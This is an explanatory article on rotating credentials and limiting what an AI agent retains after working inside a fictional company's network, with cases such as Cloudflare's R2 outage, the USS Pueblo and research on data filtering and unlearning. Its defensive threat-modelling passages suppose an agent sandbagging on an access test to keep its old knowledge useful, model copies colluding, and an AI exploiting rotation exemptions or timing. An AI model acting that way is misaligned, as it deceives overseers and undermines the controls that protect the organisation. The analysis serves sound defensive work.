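To catch new credentials that an old one could have read, the tester needs three facts about each change: when staff saved the new credential, which old credentials could read the place where they saved it, and when staff revoked those old credentials. The new credential passes only if staff revoked all of them before saving it. If it fails, the tester adds it to the list of exposed credentials and repeats the check for everything it could read.

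The password store's access log may show that nobody opened the new token during those 50 hours. That is reassuring if the log is complete and nobody could have used the old token to alter it. Otherwise staff should replace the database token again, which should be quick, since they have just done it.

New tokens also fail this check if, when staff saved them, the agent still had an open session or an account that could access the store.

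### An outage caused by rotation

Trivy's experience suggests revoking everything at once. Organisations hesitate to do that because it can stop their own systems from working, as it did at Cloudflare in 2025.

The service that failed was R2, which stores files for Cloudflare's customers. Its front end, the part that receives customers' requests, uses a key to get into the storage system behind it, and engineers replace that key regularly. Jones gives the timeline for 21 March 2025:

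| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19:49 | Engineers create a new key and leave the old one working |
| 20:19 | They install the new key, but on a development copy of the front end |
| 20:37 | They delete the old key |
| 21:38 | Customers' requests begin to fail |
| 22:30 | Engineers install another new key, again on the development copy |
| 22:36 | They discover the mistake |
| 22:45 | They install the key in the right place, and the service recovers |

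For 67 minutes, customers couldn't save anything to R2, and about 35% of attempts to read files failed. Several other Cloudflare services that depend on R2 also had trouble. No data was lost.

The engineers had left one setting out of a typed command, so it used the development copy by default. They had kept both keys working for 48 minutes to avoid an outage, but this didn't help because they never checked which key the real front end was using.

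Trivy seems to have had a smaller problem of this kind. The failed jobs that led Proulx to correct his article were six consecutive runs of one scheduled task over about a day and a half. This is consistent with staff replacing a token before updating everything that used it.

A manager who has been through an outage like R2's has an understandable reason to put off the next rotation. An outage is immediate, and everybody knows who caused it. Leaving an old token in place usually has no visible effect, as at Cloudflare during the 27 days before the intruder started using the credentials from Okta.

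### Testing before revocation

Cloudflare changed its procedure after the R2 outage. The front end now records the last few characters of the key ID it is using, and engineers have to see the new key's ID in the storage system's logs before they delete the old key. They also have to use a release tool that selects the right copy of the service, instead of typing the command, and at least two people have to check the change.

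Penrow can do the same with each token. Staff install the new token, wait until the service's records show every program using it, and then revoke the old one. If the service allows it, they can disable the old token for a day before deleting it, and turn it back on for a few minutes if an important program fails.

Even a small chance of error matters when there are many tokens to replace. If each replacement has a 1% chance of causing an outage, Penrow has a 45% chance of at least one outage while replacing all 60. If testing catches nine out of ten mistakes, that falls to 6%. (Both error rates are invented.)

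But the old token keeps working during testing. If it can open the password store where staff save the new ones, a careful staged switch creates the same opening that Trivy's maintainers described. Penrow's plan replaces the 16 most dangerous tokens on the first day and the other 44 over the next two, so if one of the 44 can open the password store, the 16 new tokens are exposed for up to two days.

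Penrow can avoid most of the conflict by first revoking, all at once, every old credential that can read stored secrets or create accounts, and accepting a short outage if one follows. There should be few of these credentials, and staff can work out in advance which programs need them. Once those credentials are revoked, staff can create the new tokens and switch the remaining programs over in stages, because no old token that still works can reveal a new one.

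If Penrow can't tolerate even a short outage, it could set up a second password store that no old credential can open and save the new tokens there. Programs would move to the new store one at a time. This takes more preparation, but Penrow knows when its agent's task will end, so it can build the empty store beforehand.

A rough calculation can show how long an overlap is reasonable for the tokens that staff switch in stages. Suppose misuse of a token would cost $1 million and there is a 1% chance of an attempt each day. Each hour of overlap then costs about $420 in expected losses. Suppose also that revoking the token without a test has a 10% chance of causing a $50,000 outage, and that testing reduces the chance to 1%. Testing therefore saves an expected $4,500, so it is worth doing if it takes less than about 11 hours.

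Suppose someone is trying to misuse the token about once a day. An hour of overlap then costs about $41,000, so Penrow should revoke the token immediately. The Trivy team was closer to this situation, since it knew an attacker had stolen and used a token. After an ordinary AI task with no sign of misuse, a few hours of testing is sensible.

### Giving a tester the old notes

An AI's notes also contain information that no service can reject, such as the network map, machine names and staff habits. Penrow can check whether this information still helps by measuring how much better a tester does with the old notes than without them.

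Staff would build two isolated copies of the relevant part of the network, one from before the rotation and one from after it. They would put a harmless file on the backup server in each copy and ask testers to read it. All testers would start with the same ordinary account and have the same time limit, and only their notes would differ.

The copy of the old network can contain the old tokens, as long as Penrow's real services refuse them all. The copy of the new network needs its own tokens and addresses, generated the same way as the real ones, because otherwise Penrow would expose its new settings to the testers.

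AI agents are convenient testers because staff can run the same agent hundreds of times, each time with a fresh context. The table shows an invented example with 200 runs in each cell.

| What the tester receives | Reached the file before rotation | Reached the file after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Old map only | 45% | 35% |
| Old tokens only | 85% | 20% |
| All the old notes | 90% | 35% |

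Before the rotation, a tester with all the notes succeeded 70 percentage points more often than a tester with none (bottom and top rows). Afterwards, the advantage was 15 points. Penrow can express this as a score:

share of the advantage left = (35 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 21%

The rotation has therefore removed about 79% of what the notes were worth for this task. The middle rows show that the rest comes from the old map, since a tester with only the map does as well as one with all the notes, and the old tokens no longer help at all. Before replacing any more tokens, Penrow should check what the map still reveals, such as which machine is allowed to connect to the backup server.

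Penrow needs many runs to trust a score like this. With 200 runs in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining advantage is about 6 to 24 points. With 20 in each group, it would be about −12 to 42, so Penrow couldn't tell whether the notes still helped. Human testers are too expensive to use hundreds of times, and a person who has done the task once already knows the network on the second attempt.

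The score can also improve for a bad reason. Suppose staff had left the new tokens in a file that every account could read. Testers with and without the notes might then both succeed 90% of the time, and the advantage would fall to zero even though the network was less safe than before. Penrow therefore also has to check the success rate without notes. In the table it stayed at 20%, so one tester in five could reach the backups with no inside knowledge, a weakness that rotation can't fix.

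A low score is also less convincing if the model might not have been trying. A model that suspected a test and wanted its old knowledge to stay useful would have a reason to fail. The 90% success rate on the old network shows that the model can use such notes, but not that it tried as hard on the new one. Penrow should repeat the test with a model from a different developer, and give the notes to a skilled person at least once. If either gets in using something the first model ignored, Penrow needs to change that too.

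## Knowledge that rotation cannot make stale

In the example test, the old map was still useful after the rotation. Some of the other knowledge in Penrow's exposure register would stay useful after any number of rotations, and the best response depends on why it lasts.

| What the AI learned | Why it lasts | What helps instead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key fixed in a chip, or a fingerprint | Nobody can change the original | Replace the component, or require a second check | New hardware, slower logins |
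| Encrypted data and its old key | The owner can't reach the copy | Make the contents useless, if possible | Changing everything the data reveals |
| A software flaw | It works until someone repairs it | Repair it | Testing and some downtime |
| Architecture, source code and staff habits | They change slowly | Take secrets out of them, and split tasks | Engineering time, slower work |
| How defences work in general | It stays true | Limit what the AI can reach later | Work the AI could have done |

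### Keys in chips and fingerprints

In 2002, Andrew Huang, a researcher at MIT, extracted a secret key from Microsoft's first Xbox games console. Microsoft had built the key into a chip, and the console used it to decrypt its start-up program. Anyone with the key could encrypt a different program, and the console would run it. Microsoft changed the chip in later consoles but couldn't change the key in those it had already sold.

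A manufacturer can avoid this by using a pair of keys. The device holds only a public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, and the manufacturer keeps the private key. An AI that reads everything in the device learns nothing that would let it sign a false update. If the private key leaks, the problem returns, so some manufacturers build in several public keys and a way to permanently disable each one, which allows a few rotations over the device's life. These features add little to the cost of a new design, but owners of older devices usually have to buy new ones to get them.

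Fingerprints are harder to deal with because, unlike passwords, they cannot be changed. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, said that intruders had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

An organisation in this position can stop accepting a fingerprint alone. If a door or a login also requires a hardware key, someone with a copied print still can't get in. The organisation has to buy a key for each person and help those who lose theirs.

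### Copied data and unrepaired flaws

A new encryption key can't protect a file that an AI has already copied along with the old key. Penrow's staff can still make any passwords in the file useless by replacing them, but they can't change customers' home addresses. Penrow could only have limited that exposure by storing fewer addresses.

If Penrow encrypts each night's full backup with a different key, an AI that has read one key can open only one backup. But that backup contains most of what is in the others, so changing keys mainly protects data that Penrow adds or changes later.

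Software flaws last until somebody fixes them. In May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 Windows computers through a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until it leaked. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Changing every password on a computer without the fix would not have stopped the attack.

Repairing a flaw makes it permanently useless to an attacker, while Penrow has to keep repeating a rotation. The repair takes time to test, may require a short outage, and could introduce a new flaw. The larger difficulty is that an AI may have noticed a flaw that nobody at Penrow knows about. The register can list the code the AI read but not what the AI worked out from it.

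### The capture of the USS *Pueblo*

On 23 January 1968, North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo*, a US Navy ship that intercepted radio signals, along with its cipher machines. The United States had designed the machines with the risk of capture in mind, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

The Department of Defense's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo* explains that for 30 years the US had generally avoided relying solely on guarding the equipment. Operators set up every cipher machine aboard the Pueblo using key lists or key cards. Someone with a machine but not the right key couldn't read messages that other ships sent with the same type of machine. When news of the ship's capture reached Washington, officials immediately began replacing all the keys it carried.

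Waiting for the next scheduled key change would not have been safe. According to a damage assessment by NSA (1969), the ship had orders to carry ten machines and 15 key lists covering five networks for January, February and March, so the captors could have had the next two months' keys as well as the current ones. Penrow would make the same mistake if it stored next month's tokens where an agent could read them.

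Officials also misjudged what the ship had aboard. The Department of Defense's *Section V Cryptographic Damage Assessment* records that, until they debriefed the crew in December 1968, eleven months after the capture, they presumed the crew had left other material ashore as directed. Replacing every key as soon as they heard of the capture was a good decision partly because it didn't depend on an exact list of what was aboard.

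New keys couldn't make the machines' design or the manuals secret again. *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, quotes an evaluation that the loss of specific messages was probably small but that the loss of technology and doctrine could do major long-term harm. The captors could also learn from the crew, and NSA's *Cryptologic Cryptographic Damage Assessment* says that they interrogated the ship's communications technicians extensively during those eleven months.

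### John Walker's key lists

The design protected US messages only as long as the keys stayed secret, and a US Navy warrant officer named John Walker was already selling them. According to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, he began spying for the Soviet Union in December 1967. Station HYPO, a blog on naval codebreaking, reports that he left keys for the KW-7, a type of machine on the *Pueblo*, at a hiding place in Virginia in early January 1968. His spy ring operated until 1985.

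Crypto Museum argues that losing the KW-7's design would not have harmed US communications if the enemy had no keys. Walker's keys made the design valuable. Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013), a blog post about a declassified NSA history from 1992, reports that the *Pueblo*'s material gave the Soviets everything they needed to read certain naval communications. The post says North Korea likely gave the material to the Soviet Union, and Crypto Museum treats this transfer as an assumption.

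Replacing the keys worked against the captors, who had no way to get the next ones, but not against Walker's ring, which could copy new lists as the Navy issued them. A monthly key changes about 200 times in 17 years, but that doesn't help against someone who receives every new list. Old keys were useful to the Soviets too, because they could decrypt any messages they had recorded from a given month whenever that month's list arrived.

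An AI with Penrow's architecture in its notes is in much the same position as the captors. It becomes far more dangerous if it can also read the current tokens, or if it shares notes with another agent that can. Penrow can tolerate an AI knowing the architecture for years, provided that it keeps the current tokens from that AI and from any agent it shares notes with.

### When the AI knows the rotation rule

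An agent that works at Penrow for long enough will also learn how the company's rotation works. It may read the procedure, or just notice that tokens change when a task ends. Penrow can make this knowledge out of date only by changing the procedure, and the next agent would learn the new one.

Knowing the rotation procedure is harmless if every new value is random and the procedure leaves nothing out. The Navy's operators all knew that keys changed every month, but they couldn't use that to predict next month's key.

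Exceptions to rotation are the main danger. Suppose the procedure exempts five of Penrow's 60 tokens because they belong to old programs. An AI that has kept all 60 but doesn't know about the exemption has a 1 in 12 chance of choosing a working token on its first attempt, and a failed login may raise an alarm. If it has read the procedure, it can try those five first.

An AI that knows the timing could also act just before a change, which is another reason to use tokens that last only an hour. If staff would be uncomfortable showing the procedure to an agent, they should find out which part worries them and fix it.

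### Splitting tasks

Penrow can keep an AI from gaining some lasting knowledge by dividing a job among several instances, so that no instance sees the whole. This works particularly well for knowledge of the architecture, because much of its value is in how the parts connect.

If Penrow divides its 200 machines into ten groups of 20 and gives each group to a separate instance, each instance sees both ends of only 190 of the 19,900 possible pairs of machines, or about 1%. Together, the ten instances see 1,900 pairs, less than 10% of the total. Something other than these instances has to set up the connections between groups, preferably a person or a simple program that makes no decisions of its own.

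Splitting also helps when a misuse needs several items. Suppose it needs three, each of three instances has a different one, and each item has a 10% chance of leaking into notes that all three instances can read. An instance can get all three items only if at least two leak. If the leaks are independent, the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 2.8%. A single agent doing the whole job would have all three items from the start.

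Assuming independence is optimistic, because one careless setting could put everything in the shared notes. Copies of the same model might also help each other if their aims were bad. If a developer later trains a model on all the transcripts, that model could learn all the pieces.

The extra work can be considerable. If the original job took 15 working days, including two to learn how the system worked, ten instances would together spend 20 days learning it. Total agent time would rise from 15 days to 33, though the instances could work in parallel. Penrow would also need to check that their pieces fit together.

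### Limiting later access

Some of what an agent learns is general, such as how companies usually arrange their backups or what monitoring tools tend to record. Engineers learn the same things from textbooks and experience. This knowledge doesn't expire, and Penrow wouldn't want to remove it, because an agent without it would be bad at the job.

Penrow can limit what an AI with this understanding has access to. It could keep the agent that rebuilt the deployment system away from the backups, the audit draws and the scanner updates, and still let that agent work elsewhere. The restriction should also cover any other agent that can read that agent's notes and any model trained on its transcripts.

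Excluding an AI from a system is usually the quickest measure, because staff only have to change permissions, but Penrow loses the work the AI would have done there. That loss is small when one agent is excluded from three systems. If Penrow excluded every later model from the same developer, it might have to change suppliers, and the new supplier's model would soon learn the same things if it had the same access.

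### Leaving knowledge out of training

Developers can also try to keep knowledge out of a model's weights. They can filter the material out of the training data, or they can use unlearning, which means training a finished model further to remove something it has learned. Neither method affects notes, logs or files.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version used a small classifier to decide which of those documents to remove from the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as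 training.

The filtered models performed about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on the dangerous biology. They largely stayed that way through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier methods had withstood.

But the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. They did well when O'Brien's team gave them 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. Adding a method that disrupts how a model processes such text made the supplied information harder to use, but no combination the team tested withstood both retraining and supplied passages.

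A later experiment makes filtering look much weaker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in retraining to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method, on the largest model | Retraining text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
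| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million tokens |

A hundred thousand tokens (top row) is about the length of one novel. For the suppression method (bottom row), Glarou and Jaggi interrupted ordinary training after every 50 steps to take one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. This made the filtering about 20 times harder to undo, compared with three times harder in their smallest model. They still call the amounts of retraining small in absolute terms.

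The two studies probably got such different results because they measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, without learning many facts. O'Brien's team asked its models about particular facts, which is closer to what Penrow cares about. Those models were also larger and trained on far more data.

### Training a model to forget

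Unlearning is attractive because developers can apply it to a finished model, but the 2025 evidence on how long it lasts was mostly discouraging. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cited research in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. The update described filtering training data as more robust, but said developers can't easily be sure they have removed every harmful document.

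Retraining can even restore facts that aren't in the new training text. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn the dates of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on 80% of the events and tested it on the other 20%.

| Method | Correct dates after unlearning | Correct dates after retraining on other events | General knowledge score |
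|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 68.4% | Not tested | 65.1% |
| RMU, a widely used method | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with two newer techniques | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| A different method with the same two techniques | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

With the widely used method, the model regained nearly all its lost accuracy after retraining on text that didn't contain the dates in the test, so it must still have stored most of those dates.

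Xiao's team explain this by looking at the model's internal activity, which varies a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few directions with large variation. Many facts share those directions, so retraining on some facts also restores others. In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

1 − e^(−cσ²n)

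where σ² is the variance along a direction, *n* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. One of the newer techniques therefore concentrates the unlearning in the directions with little variation.

In the bottom row of the table, the dates mostly stayed forgotten and the model lost little general knowledge, which is encouraging. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also reports a lasting effect with another method. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of five forgotten topics, its model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. A competing method in the same tests was much easier to reverse, so a developer's claim to have "unlearned" something means little without the name of the method and the results of a retraining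 test.

Forgotten knowledge can also be recovered without retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lucki and colleagues, who restored a model's score on dangerous biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing its weights. They concluded that existing unlearning methods mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

### Facts about one organisation

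Most of this research concerns science rather than secrets like Penrow's. Many documents cover the same biology, and a model can infer some of it from related facts. A server's address, by contrast, may appear in only a few transcripts, and the model could not infer it from anything else it has learned.

The closest experiment is by Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and an identity number, and trained two models until both could reproduce every fact. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the facts and tried to recover those facts, using full access to the models.

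One method for making a model forget facts caused it to answer questions about postcodes with nonsense, as if it had forgotten them completely. Hu and colleagues still recovered up to 97% of the postcode information. That test covered only five people and gave credit for each correct character, so 97% is equivalent to about 29 of 30 characters. They also recovered most of the facts from a model that another method had taught to refuse to answer. One of the five methods resisted recovery better, but traces of the facts remained.

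They also trained a model on everything except the facts to be forgotten. The same recovery methods did about as well as guessing on this model, because it had never learned the facts.

This suggests filtering should work better for Penrow's secrets than for biology. The developer can leave out every transcript from Penrow, so it doesn't need a classifier to recognise the relevant text. Retraining is also less of a threat, because text that taught the model Penrow's addresses would have to contain them, and anyone who had that text wouldn't need the model. The exceptions are facts a model could find in a public job advertisement or guess, such as a server name that follows a pattern.

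Unlearning looks like a poor choice for the same secrets, even with the newer methods. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that developers must first identify what the model should forget and write it out as data. Penrow would therefore have to give its supplier a list of its most sensitive facts, which would itself be a serious exposure. The supplier would also have to change a model that it may provide to millions of other customers.

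Retraining the model from scratch without Penrow's data would remove the facts, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls this prohibitively expensive for large models. Developers can divide the training data into parts so they only need to retrain the part of the system that used the unwanted data. They have to set this up before training, though, so it doesn't help with a model that is already in use.

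Penrow should therefore get its supplier to agree in advance not to train on its transcripts. This may require a more expensive contract, and it gives the supplier less data for improving its models. The agreement also doesn't prevent lookup. A model that has never seen Penrow's map can learn it in minutes if the map is on a wiki it can read, just as O'Brien's filtered models could use a passage they were given.

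### Penrow's source code

Penrow's first agent has read all of the deployment system's code. Rewriting the code would take months, and another AI that did the work would know the new version as well as the first agent knew the old one. Penrow should instead make the code safe for an AI to know, starting by removing any passwords, seeds or key formulas and replacing the secrets they exposed. Cloudflare likewise concentrated on replacing its credentials after an intruder reached its source code.

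Staff then need to look for flaws. Suppose the agent noticed four flaws that nobody at Penrow knows about, and a review has an 80% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the review has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of finding all four. A second review, equally good and independent of the first, raises the chance of finding each flaw to 96% and the chance of finding all four to 85%.

Two similar models would probably miss some of the same flaws, so at least one reviewer should be a person or a model from a different developer. Each AI reviewer also learns about the flaws it finds, so Penrow should end that reviewer's access when the review is over and repair the most serious flaws first.

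That still leaves a 15% chance that the agent knows of a flaw the reviews missed. Penrow can reduce the damage by having a separate system check that a person has approved each release before any machine installs it. A flaw in the deployment code would then be less useful by itself, though urgent releases would have to wait for approval.

### Penrow's chip key

The key in Penrow's parcel scanners is harder to deal with. Even after Penrow replaces the token used to publish updates, someone who has the key could install a false update by cable if the scanners also accept updates that way.

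Suppose Penrow has 1,500 scanners that cost $400 each and are halfway through their working lives. Replacing them all now would cost $600,000, but Penrow would have to buy new ones eventually, so the cost of replacing them early is about $300,000. If a false update would cause a $2 million loss, early replacement is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of one over the scanners' remaining life by at least 15 percentage points.

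Blocking the cable ports with $10 locks would cost $15,000 in total. This is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a false update by more than 0.75 percentage points. Staff would need to unlock a scanner to repair it. A determined person could break the lock, but doing so takes time and leaves a mark.

Penrow can also limit what a scanner can do, on the assumption that somebody will eventually install a false update. If its other systems accept only parcel numbers and delivery times from scanners, a compromised scanner could send parcels to the wrong depot but couldn't open the customer database. Setting this up might take an engineer a few weeks, and it would also protect Penrow from a stolen scanner.

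When the scanners wear out, Penrow should buy models that hold only a public key. The next agent could then read the whole setup file without learning how to sign an update.
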